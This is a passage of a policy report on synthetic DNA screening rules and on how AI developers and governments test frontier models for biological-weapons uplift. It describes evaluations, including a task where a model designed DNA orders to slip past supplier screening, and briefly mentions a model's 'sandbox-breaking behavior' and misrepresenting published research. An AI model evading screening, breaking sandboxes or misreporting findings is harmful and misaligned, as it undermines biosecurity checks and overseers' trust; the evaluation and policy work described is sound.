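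The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) was drafting its own version at the same time. It began with the *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009) and issued final guidance in October 2010. Industry and government disagreed about how to read a search result. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* explains that the federal method considered only the closest match in the database, whereas IGSC members had a person review the full list of matches. The federal method was easier to define and examined sequences at higher resolution. The industry method relied more on trained staff, whom not every supplier could afford.

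The 2010 guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) was voluntary and covered only double-stranded DNA. HHS replaced it 13 years later with guidance for everyone who supplies or uses synthetic DNA and RNA (HHS, 2023). The new guidance recommended screening for any sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity, not just those from regulated pathogens. It also covered makers of benchtop synthesizers, which produce DNA in the customer's own laboratory.

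The first real obligation came through President Biden's executive order on AI, which led the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to issue the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). The framework put the obligation on buyers by requiring laboratories with federal life sciences funding to buy only from suppliers that met its conditions. This gave suppliers anywhere in the world a commercial reason to comply.

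The White House planned to introduce screening in two stages, which *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* summarises. From 26 April 2025, suppliers would check sequences of at least 200 nucleotides (the letters of DNA or RNA) against lists of controlled agents. From 13 October 2026, they would check sequences as short as 50 nucleotides and look for dangerous functions as well as listed organisms. Suppliers vouched for their own compliance, as Eurofins Genomics, part of a European group, did in *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance*.

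On 5 May 2025, nine days after the first stage was due to begin, President Trump ordered the science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The office missed that deadline by 15 months. Meanwhile, suppliers had to prepare for a second stage that might never apply. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) noted on 2 October 2026 that the government still had not issued the promised guidance for the change due on 13 October. The replacement policy came out about three weeks after the change was due.

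### The American rules of November 2026

The White House set out the new rules in NSTM-6, the 2026 National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological security, summarises the main terms. The policy binds organisations that receive federal life sciences funding, directly or as subrecipients. They may buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified "Adherent Suppliers".

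Certified suppliers must screen orders of 50 nucleotides or more with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. They must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will write the screening standards and maintain the list of sequences of concern. It will also test suppliers and software with simulated suspicious orders, whereas under the 2024 framework suppliers mostly certified themselves.

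The penalties fall mainly on buyers. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities will probably stop letting laboratories choose their own suppliers. Compliance also affects payment under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government.

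The US government will phase in the rules over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of *Science*'s reporting. Counted from 5 November 2026, that period ends on 11 October 2027, which is consistent with NTI's report that the rules take full effect in October 2027.

Specialists received the policy fairly well. Drew Endy of Stanford told *Science* that the move from voluntary to verified screening was real progress, but he doubted that NIST would have enough money to do the work in time. NIST's duties under the policy depend on funding. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the rules, though he found some key terms vague and expected a heavy workload for biosafety officers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules apply only in the United States and don't cover ways of altering organisms without made-to-order DNA.

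The policy's main gap is that private laboratories, companies and individuals without federal funding can still buy from any supplier. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about a quarter of human pathogen research in the United States takes place without federal funding. Trump's 2025 order aimed to extend screening to that research, but a funding condition cannot do so. A later president could also rewrite the policy without congressional approval.

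### Why the industry wants a law

Congress has two main bills that could close this gap. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), introduced by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar in January 2026, would have the Commerce Department require suppliers to screen orders and customers. It would cover every supplier that sells to American customers and add audits and adversarial tests, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. A House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. NTI wants Congress to merge the bills and pass the result early in the session that opens in January 2027. Bills not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

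The proposal for a law has unusually broad support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter from June signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American DNA companies. Both groups have a commercial interest in the outcome. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* notes that the burden of screening falls mostly on DNA suppliers, so AI companies can support a law at little cost. Suppliers that already screen would like their competitors to have the same expenses. Gammack says companies that skip screening may win orders that careful ones lose.

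These interests affect what a law is likely to contain, but they don't weaken the case for one. Mehta and Hopkins warn of regulatory capture, because large suppliers can comply more easily than small ones and might welcome requirements that keep newcomers out. AI companies might also prefer lawmakers to focus on DNA orders rather than on their models' outputs.

Some US states have moved ahead of Congress. A California statute from 2022 covers gene synthesis purchases by the state's public universities, and a bill introduced in February 2026 would require screening more widely. Gammack thinks a patchwork of state laws would be hard to administer and easy to avoid.

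### The United Kingdom, the European Union and China

Most governments have no screening policy. Mehta and Hopkins identify three outside the United States that have issued or proposed one.

| Place | Measure | Whom it covers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | NSTM-6 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them | In force as a funding condition, with full effect in October 2027 |
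| United States | S. 3741 | All suppliers that sell to American customers | Bill |
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance of October 2024 | Suppliers, customers and makers of benchtop machines | Voluntary |
| European Union | Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025 | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Proposal, with adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Suppliers, including private ones | Stalled over provisions on genetic modification |
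| China | No national screening policy | None | Some large suppliers follow the IGSC protocol |

British guidance closely follows the American guidance of 2023. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* explains that, under the British version, suppliers should also ask customers to update their information every 18 months and, for some organisms, to prove that they are legally allowed to have the sequence. Nobody enforces the guidance, and the British government has nothing comparable to the American funding condition.

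The European proposal is stricter than the American policy because it would bind suppliers directly, whoever their customers are. Member states would audit suppliers according to risk and could fine them up to 5% of annual worldwide revenue. Benchtop machines would need built-in screening. The European Parliament and the member states can still change the proposal, and enforcement could vary between countries.

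China matters most among the countries without a screening policy. ChinaTalk estimates that it has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers. Two of the larger ones, BGI and Tsingke, belong to the IGSC and attest that they screen. Mehta and Hopkins attribute the lack of policy in China and India to weaker diplomatic ties with the United States, and New Zealand's bill to close ties. Their explanation is plausible, but they rely on a handful of cases and assume that screening policy spreads from the United States. Chinese regulators may have other priorities, or see little reason to add a rule while the large suppliers already screen for their foreign customers.

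ChinaTalk recommends that the United States and China put screening on the agenda of their AI talks. Neither country would have to restrict its AI companies, and each would gain if the other's suppliers screened orders. Sharing information about suspicious customers would be harder. Mehta and Hopkins think distrust already discourages this sharing, although it is often what reveals that a customer has approached several suppliers.

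### How ISO made its standard

In 2024 ISO published ISO 20688-2, which covers the production and quality control of synthetic genes, gene fragments and genomes. Zakaria and colleagues call it the first globally negotiated technical standard on screening orders for synthetic DNA. Most of it concerns matters such as purity and yield, but producers following it are also expected to manage biological risk, including by screening sequences and customers.

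*Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* quotes the ISO wording on screening as "producers should make use of a DNA sequence screening mechanism". ISO documents use "should" for recommendations and "shall" for requirements, so a company could probably argue that it met this sentence without screening every order.

A new ISO standard starts with a proposal from a national standards body, a committee's secretariat, another committee, certain partner organisations or ISO's own management. A company or laboratory normally has to go through its national body. Each national body chooses whether to join a committee as a participating member, which must vote and is expected to contribute, or as an observing member, which receives documents and may comment.

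The participating members then vote on whether to start work. A proposal needs the support of two-thirds of those voting, and in a committee with more than 16 participating members, at least five must also promise to provide experts. The experts write a working draft, the committee comments on it, and a revised draft goes to all of ISO's full members for a 12-week vote. A final vote may follow. The draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members vote in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against, not counting abstentions or negative votes without a technical reason.

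This gives outsiders more power than they have in many forums. Suppose a committee has 30 participating members, and 22 vote for a draft and 8 against. The draft has its two-thirds majority but fails because 8 is more than a quarter of 30. If ten other full members that had no part in the drafting also vote in favour, the draft passes, because 8 is only a fifth of 40.

Countries that are not participating members can also block a draft. If all 30 participating members vote in favour and 11 other countries vote against, 11 of the 41 votes (about 27%) are negative and the draft fails. But no country can block a draft alone, whereas Russia or the United States can do so in the BWC. ISO would also disregard a negative vote without a technical reason, so it would not help to object that a text gives too much credit to a rival, which may have been the American objection to the Tianjin guidelines.

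Drafting matters more than voting. The committee responsible for ISO 20688-2 is TC 276, on biotechnology, and ISO lists Germany's standards body, DIN, as its secretariat. A secretariat is supposed to be neutral, but it organises meetings and circulates drafts, so it has a good idea of what members will accept. A representative of BIO Deutschland, the German biotechnology association, led the committee's group on terminology in 2019.

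The United States takes part in TC 276 through an advisory group at NIST. Any interested American organisation can join for free, comment on drafts and vote on the American position. The 2022 membership list includes drug companies such as Bristol Myers Squibb, universities such as Cornell, and the State Department. Canada follows TC 276 through a national committee. China hosted a TC 276 meeting in Shenzhen in 2015, the United States hosted one in Washington in 2016, and Japan hosted one in Tokyo in 2019.

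None of these hosts and office-holders is from Africa or Latin America. This suggests that countries in those regions had little to do with organising the work, though they may have voted in the ballots. The committee's partner organisations include the European Commission and several biobanking networks, one of which covers Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The IGSC is not among them, although individual suppliers can send experts through their national bodies.

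### How the rules reach other countries

These texts can affect a country that had no part in any of them when its laboratories buy from a foreign supplier. A supplier that belongs to the IGSC should screen every customer, wherever the customer is. An American funding condition also affects suppliers abroad, since a company in Europe or Asia has to obtain certification to sell to a federally funded laboratory.

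The size of this effect depends on how much DNA the covered laboratories buy. Mehta and Hopkins put the American share of world purchases at roughly 30–40%, and estimate that a rule for the whole American market could reduce risk in about half of global orders, because foreign suppliers would also adopt it. The November policy covers only part of that market. If federally funded laboratories made half of American purchases, the policy would directly cover 15–20% of world purchases. Those laboratories' true share could be quite different, since drug companies are also large buyers.

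Suppliers decide how far to apply the policy beyond those orders. One that sells to both federal and private customers may find it simpler to screen everybody, but NTI notes that it is not required to. Screening is easier to vary by country than compliance with many product rules, because the software can treat customers in different countries differently. A supplier with no federally funded customers has little reason to seek certification.

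Certification will also make NIST's list of sequences of concern influential abroad. Other countries have no vote on that list, although they can vote on ISO standards. A certified supplier is likely to use one list for all its customers, so an American agency could decide which orders from Brazil or Indonesia receive extra scrutiny. The approved screening software will report flagged orders directly to American authorities such as the FBI. If suppliers run foreign orders through the same system, some governments may object to details of their scientists' work going to the United States.

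Mehta and Hopkins see market access as a substitute for diplomacy, since suppliers must comply to make the sale. They also recommend that the United States align its rules with ISO standards. That would give other countries some influence over the screening method, but probably not over the list, because ISO 20688-2 was not designed for maintaining one.

### What screening costs suppliers and laboratories

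To screen orders, a supplier has to pay for software, staff who can interpret a match, and secure records. It also loses revenue when it refuses an order or a customer gets tired of waiting. Large suppliers can spread these costs over many orders. A small supplier may have nobody who can judge whether a flagged gene is dangerous, and it may have to pay even to read the ISO standard, because ISO's national members sell its publications.

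Overlapping rules add to the burden on suppliers. Zakaria and colleagues note that frameworks differ in their definitions of a risky sequence, minimum lengths and procedures for doubtful orders. A supplier without a biosecurity specialist may not know which framework to follow first. The paper also cites British and European cost-benefit studies that found screening worthwhile even after counting suppliers' and researchers' concerns. But everyone benefits while the supplier bears most of the cost, so a small company can reasonably decide not to screen even if it agrees that screening is worthwhile.

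Screening also burdens laboratories. A researcher who orders a flagged sequence has to explain the work and perhaps supply a permit, which may be harder for those at institutions the supplier's staff don't recognise. Laboratories in poorer countries could be the worst affected. A refused or delayed order can hold up ordinary disease research for weeks. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) lists the goals for 2030 of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. They include cheap and easy access for legitimate customers, and screening of both orders and customers by more than 80% of companies.

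### IBBIS and the suppliers that do not screen

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, tries to lower these costs and bring in suppliers that the national rules do not reach. NTI developed the idea and launched IBBIS as an independent organisation in 2024. IBBIS provides free screening software called the Common Mechanism, runs a consortium that works on shared screening standards, and maps the world's DNA suppliers.

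The IBBIS map lists more than 700 suppliers, but outsiders can identify screening from public information at only 69 of them, or about 10%. This figure and the IGSC's claim to about 80% of world capacity could both be roughly right if a few large suppliers make most of the DNA, because the map counts companies rather than capacity. The map also misses companies that screen without advertising it.

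IBBIS also interviewed researchers in 15 African countries, who reported little or no screening by their suppliers and attributed this mainly to the lack of clear national rules. However, a supplier can screen a harmless order without the customer noticing, so these reports are better evidence that suppliers seldom ask African customers questions than that suppliers don't check the sequences.

Zakaria and colleagues, who include an IBBIS author, argue that governments should treat screening as a spectrum. New suppliers could start with basic sequence and identity checks, then add more advanced methods as they gain experience. Otherwise, in their view, rich countries will set requirements so high that other suppliers give up. This is a sensible way to increase participation, but it conflicts somewhat with their point that the least strict supplier determines how well the whole system protects.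 A company with only basic checks could advertise that it screens and still miss the orders that matter most.

IBBIS has no legal authority, so it can offer a tool but cannot make a supplier install it, keep it up to date or act on a match. Its founders chose Switzerland partly to avoid its being seen as an extension of one country, but it grew out of an American nonprofit, which may matter to governments that already distrust American rules. Experts from Africa, Asia, Europe and North America helped to develop the Common Mechanism, but advising on a tool gives countries much less say than the formal vote that member states have in ISO.

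Its public map also creates a dilemma. Responsible customers benefit from knowing which suppliers screen, and governments need to know where the gaps are. But Sentinel Bio wants policies and disclosures to leave bad actors unable to tell which suppliers might let an order through. Publishing regional totals and giving the details only to regulators would ease this problem, though countries with no regulator for DNA synthesis may have nobody to receive them.

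### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

Benchtop synthesizers pose a different problem because a laboratory that owns one can make DNA without ordering each sequence. The 2024 framework covered the sale of these machines. Under the November 2026 policy, new machines must also block any job that verified screening software has not authorised. The policy allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST will verify.

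Checking each use of a DNA synthesizer, instead of checking the customer at purchase, is a considerable improvement. It also makes the manufacturer responsible for software that must keep working for years after the sale. Laboratories with confidential designs may not want to send every sequence to an outside system, and those with poor internet connections could find the machines frustrating.

Gronvall's main concern is the large number of machines already in use. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange older machines, and a laboratory has little reason to give up equipment that works. Manufacturers could install the new controls in every machine they sell worldwide, which would spread the American rule through their exports. Or they could keep selling machines without the controls in countries that do not require them, at least until the European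 Union adopts its own rule or an importing country asks for the same protection.

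## Testing AI models for biological misuse

Testing AI models comes earlier than DNA screening, which can stop a biological project only when someone orders DNA. Since 2023, the leading AI companies and several governments have accepted a norm that developers should test frontier models for biological uplift before release and add safeguards if the uplift exceeds a threshold. The companies wrote the first thresholds themselves, and the Western laws that now cover testing mostly let them choose the threshold.

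### Who chose the thresholds

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI both use two levels for biology, which differ mainly in whom the model could help. A model reaches Anthropic's CB-1 level if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a known chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new one. OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels make roughly the same distinction.

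"Significantly" has no numerical definition, so a developer often can't tell whether a model has reached the threshold. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology and turned on extra safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic had made a similar decision about Claude Opus 4 in May. Waiting for proof would have taken a long time, since the first large laboratory trial of novices began only in June 2025.

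A company can also rewrite its own threshold. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes to its policy. No government had to approve the update. The earlier threshold covered models that could significantly help threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The current one is more specific but looks harder to meet, because a model can help a team a great deal without replacing anyone on it.

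Company choices also affect which dangers get tested. In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026), Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson, specialists in weapons of mass destruction, argue that developers concentrate too much on a lone terrorist with a pandemic virus. They argue that developers give much less attention to threats from states and organised groups, and to biological agents that don't spread from person to person.

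### How Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published with the models on 1 September, documents the whole process from testing to decision. The two are the same model with different safeguards, and anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is for vetted users. Most human testers and some automated tests used an earlier version without safeguards, because refusals would have hidden what the model could do.

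For CB-1, the automated tests covered tasks that a person trying to obtain a known virus would face. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology exercises, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. It scored 0.58 on virology questions that include images, where experts averaged 0.221. In a third test, the model had to design DNA orders that would get past a supplier's screening and still work. It met all the criteria for only one of ten targets. Anthropic plans to drop this test because the scores may be a poor guide to whether a design would function.

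CB-2 depends much more on human judgement. Experts worked with the model on catastrophic scenarios and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any of the company's models a 4.

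Anthropic and Frontier Design Group also ran a defensive exercise. Five PhD biologists, each paired with a language model expert, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. The teams with plant specialists did slightly better on average, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from those of the generalists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they could not have done the task without the model.

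In an automated test for CB-2, the model had to predict which altered versions of the shell of a virus used in gene therapy would still assemble. Using reasoning alone, the model did better than a simple application of ESM-2, an open protein model that many laboratories adapt.

Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 but concluded that it had not reached CB-2. It gave four reasons:

- The model rarely produced ideas that the experts considered new.
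- It tended to accept a user's framing and to offer plans that were too optimistic.
- It sometimes misrepresented what published research had found.
- It gave confident estimates that turned out to be guesses, and ignored practical limits such as laboratory space.

When a model reaches CB-1, Anthropic uses filters to block dangerous exchanges as they happen, controls who is exempt from the filters, and secures the model against theft. For both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, it also placed wider restrictions on biology than CB-1 alone had required for its weaker models. This was sensible because the CB-2 decision was becoming harder. In June, Anthropic had called its finding on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

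### How well outsiders can check the decision

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, posted on the forum LessWrong, agrees that the model probably did not reach CB-2 but finds the evidence thin. Fewer than ten experts may have done the human ratings, with only three covering chemical weapons. One test compared the model with 57 people at RNA design. The review estimates that the people had two to ten times the model's resources, so a larger budget might have raised the model's score. Its main objection is that no outside body reported on whether the decision on biological risk was right, although METR assessed the model's ability to automate AI research.

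This criticism is fair, though outsiders did more than it might suggest. SecureBio and other partners helped build the tests, and SecureBio separately reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports. But those who help design a test do not decide whether the model passed. Outsiders without access to the model can mostly judge only its documentation. For example, *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, compared how transparent and verifiable developers' system cards were, without testing the models.

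Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND raise a more basic objection in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025). They argue that safety assessments rely too much on the idea that the need for tacit laboratory knowledge will stop an attacker, which could create a false sense of security. The novice trial is some evidence against their argument, since most participants failed with or without AI, but it is much weaker evidence about people who already have some training.

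The next release did not clarify the threshold. Anthropic published Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and again decided that its model had not reached CB-2. In the model's defensive exercise, 13 of 16 participants in one scenario said they could not have finished in the 16 hours without the model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agrees with the decision but asks what result would have changed it. Without an answer, a government cannot tell in advance when stricter safeguards would apply.

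When a model passes a threshold, its safeguards may still not run everywhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the biological filters did not cover traffic from the company's human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access without those filters. The public learned of the gap because Anthropic disclosed it in its August risk report, which suggests that such reports are useful and that outsiders depend heavily on them.

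### What the summits asked for

Four international AI summits turned testing from company practice into something governments expected, though only the early ones had much to say about biology.

| Summit | Who took part | Who signed | What the text included on biological risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the European Union, with companies and researchers | All 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the EU | Biotechnology named, with cybersecurity, as an area of particular concern |
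| Seoul, May 2024 | A small group of leaders, then a wider meeting of ministers, with companies | 27 countries and the EU signed the ministers' statement; China did not. Sixteen companies signed separate commitments | AI that could meaningfully help non-state actors obtain biological weapons named as a severe risk |
| Paris, February 2025 | More than 100 countries, with companies and civil society | About 60 countries, including China and India; the United States and United Kingdom refused | No specific provision |
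| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 100 countries, with companies and civil society | Nearly 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States, China and the United Kingdom | Not among the seven themes |

Fewer countries joined the agreement on testing at Bletchley Park than signed the main declaration. On the second day, ten countries and the EU agreed with leading companies that governments should have a role in testing models before and after release. China, which had signed the declaration the day before, was not part of this agreement. Neither were India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and other signatories that do not lead in AI.

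The Seoul company commitments came closest to the current norm. The signatories, who included China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish their safety frameworks, to define the level at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below that level. They could choose both the level and the tests. *Human uplift trials*, by the American nonprofit Future of Life Institute (2025), found that only Anthropic among seven large developers had reported a trial of how much its model helped people. That trial had groups of 8 to 10 participants, who spent up to two days writing a plan. Zhipu AI had reported none, and neither had OpenAI by this count, presumably because its earlier study of 100 people concerned an older model.

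As the summits grew, biological risk dropped out of the main texts. The hosts' priorities explain this better than indifference among countries that don't lead in AI, since the few of those countries at Bletchley Park, such as India and Kenya, had signed a declaration that named biotechnology as a concern. Hosts steer the texts, and France wanted investment, while India wanted wider access to AI and more attention to its effects on ordinary users. In New Delhi, companies promised to share data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. A new American administration that disliked the language of AI safety probably mattered too, since hosts wanted its signature.

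Biology still came up on a panel held during the week of the New Delhi summit, which Digital Watch's *Advancing Scientific AI with Safety Ethics and Responsibility* (2026) transcribes. A biosecurity specialist on the panel said that AI design tools were moving risk out of the laboratory, where inspectors had controlled it, and into the design stage. He thought a single authority in Delhi could not oversee a scientific system as large and uneven as India's, and wanted institutional biosafety and information-security officers to learn to assess AI tools. The summit's formal outcome did not require them to do so.

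### Government testers and the international report

The United Kingdom and the United States announced AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, and other governments followed. In November 2024, ten members formed an international network in San Francisco: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only African member, and no Latin American country belongs. China and India have their own institutes outside the network. In December 2025, the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

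Each institute in the network has to reach its own agreement with a developer to get access to an unreleased model, and the British and American institutes have had the most success. In late 2024 they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, including for biological capabilities. The network's first three joint exercises covered other subjects, such as performance in different languages and the safety of agents, so its smaller members have gained practice in testing but little of it in biology.

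Outside testing has continued since then. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the model before release. It does not say which of them examined biology.

The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley Park, reaches many more countries. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India, Kenya and Nigeria, nominated advisers for the 2026 edition, which the United States declined to back. According to that edition, several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices who wanted biological weapons. A health ministry with no AI specialists can use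 the report to learn what testers have found. But the report depends largely on what companies and institutes choose to publish, and it makes no policy recommendations.

### Where testing became law

The European Union has the most demanding law. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. Its signatories must assess four types of risk, one of which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The Code normally requires independent evaluators, but a company can go without them if it searched early and could not find qualified ones.

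OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the Code. Meta refused, and no Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Developers that didn't sign must still comply with the Act if they sell in the EU, but they can show compliance another way.

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Most of the 27 member states have no institute that could test a frontier model for biological uplift, but they now share a regulator that can insist on seeing the evidence. The Commission needs specialists to use these powers, and companies and the British institute want to hire the same people.

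California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, before releasing a new frontier model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk, as the Act defines it, includes expert-level help in creating or releasing a biological weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Developers must disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators, but they do not have to use any. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of the 15 days California usually allows.

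China regulates AI more heavily than the United States but has concentrated on risks other than biological misuse. Companies that offer generative AI to the public must pass a security assessment, and a national standard in force since November 2025 lists 31 risks for them to test. These include political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy, but not assistance with biological weapons. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, non-binding guidance that a national standards committee issued in September 2025, warns that AI could help terrorists design and make such weapons. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a consultancy, published a more detailed voluntary framework in July 2025, with warning levels for biological risk that resemble those of American companies.

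| Rule | Whom it covers | What it requires on biological risk | Who sets the threshold | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Evaluation before release, safeguards, and a report to the Commission | The developer, subject to the Commission's review | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
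| California | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | A published framework and a summary of the assessment | The developer | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Much the same as California | The developer | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| China's rules for generative AI services | Services offered to the public | No specific test | The state, for the risks it lists | Penalties under existing laws, including suspension of the service |
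| China's Framework 2.0 | Anyone who chooses to follow it | Biological misuse named as a risk to manage | Nobody | None |

The three Western laws have made the companies' existing practice compulsory but still rely on the companies' judgement. A developer in Europe or California must have a biological threshold and follow its own procedure, but two developers can set different thresholds and both comply. The European Commission could press for a common threshold as it reviews more models. That would probably influence Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies worldwide, since they have little reason to run separate biological tests for Europe.

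Some developers want governments to go further. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed legal duties on testing, outside evaluators and disclosure. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on 30 November for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed organisations, with regulators able to block a release. A company would no longer decide for itself whether its model is too dangerous to sell. But the decision would move from an American company to an American regulator, so most countries would have no more say in it than before.

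### What the tests leave out

The laws are poorly suited to biological design tools. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if, among other things, it can generate language, images or video, and a model that generates DNA does none of these. Evo 2, one of the models behind the AI-designed phages, took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a fifth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a fiftieth of California's. The AI Act also exempts models built solely for scientific research. An academic group can therefore release a powerful design tool without any of these laws requiring it to test the tool for misuse, and it may lack the money and training to do so voluntarily.

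Testing a chatbot alone misses what it can do with a biological design tool. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, focuses on tools that contribute to biological design, especially when an AI agent operates them. The companies have good reason to study this combination, because an agent that passes its test may become more dangerous when someone else publishes a new tool. Nobody is clearly responsible for testing the agent again when that happens.

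To run a test like Anthropic's, a government needs access to a version of the model without safeguards, virologists who understand how a weapon might be made, and people who can get the best performance out of an AI system. Few governments have all three. The others rely on published results that leave out the details, including a risk report that Anthropic has partly redacted.

Defenders of a small circle say both limits are justified because an unqualified tester might wrongly declare a model safe, and an attacker could learn from detailed results which model to use and for which step. Hersman and Nelson add that companies lack classified intelligence about what real attackers are trying to do, while governments lack the companies' data on suspicious users. They want partnerships in which people with security clearances can see both. Such a partnership would almost certainly start with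 one government and its own companies, and might later admit close allies.

The need for secrecy is a strong reason to protect the test questions, the model's answers and intelligence about attackers, but a much weaker reason to exclude other countries from decisions about the threshold, the number of experts, or who checks the conclusion. Anthropic already publishes its rating scale, its benchmark scores and most of its reasoning. A trusted reviewer could see the secret material and publish only a judgement, as the reviewers of Mythos 5.1 recommend.

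The argument from competence is partly circular, because a country that never gets access to a model can't train testers. It also rests on the assumption that only expertise in attack scenarios matters, but deciding where a filter should start blocking requires knowledge of ordinary disease research too, and developers have found this difficult. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in areas such as virology. Help Net Security reports a further cut of about 40% in early testing of Fable 5.2. If the two figures are comparable, the newest version blocks about 9% of what the first one did (0.15 × 0.60). Scientists in countries where tropical diseases are common could have helped find some of the false alarms sooner.

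### Proposals for wider national measures

In December 2025 a coalition of non-governmental groups proposed that every government take on part of this work. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) came out of a dialogue between American, Chinese and other experts that INHR, a Geneva-based organisation, runs with an American think-tank. Its endorsers include the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, Tianjin University's biosecurity centre, St Petersburg State University, the United Services Institution of India and a trade and development centre with a base in Guinea. Institutions from the United States, China, Russia and India rarely agree on anything this specific about AI and biology.

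The 20 recommendations cover both biological and general-purpose models. For biological models, they include a risk assessment before development starts. Governments should build or oversee their own teams to test models, and examine how models, tools and laboratory robots work together. Testers should use safe substitutes where a laboratory check might create something dangerous. The groups also ask governments to consider limits on releasing the weights (the numbers that make a trained model work) of some models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data, and to name a national contact point for AI and biological risk.

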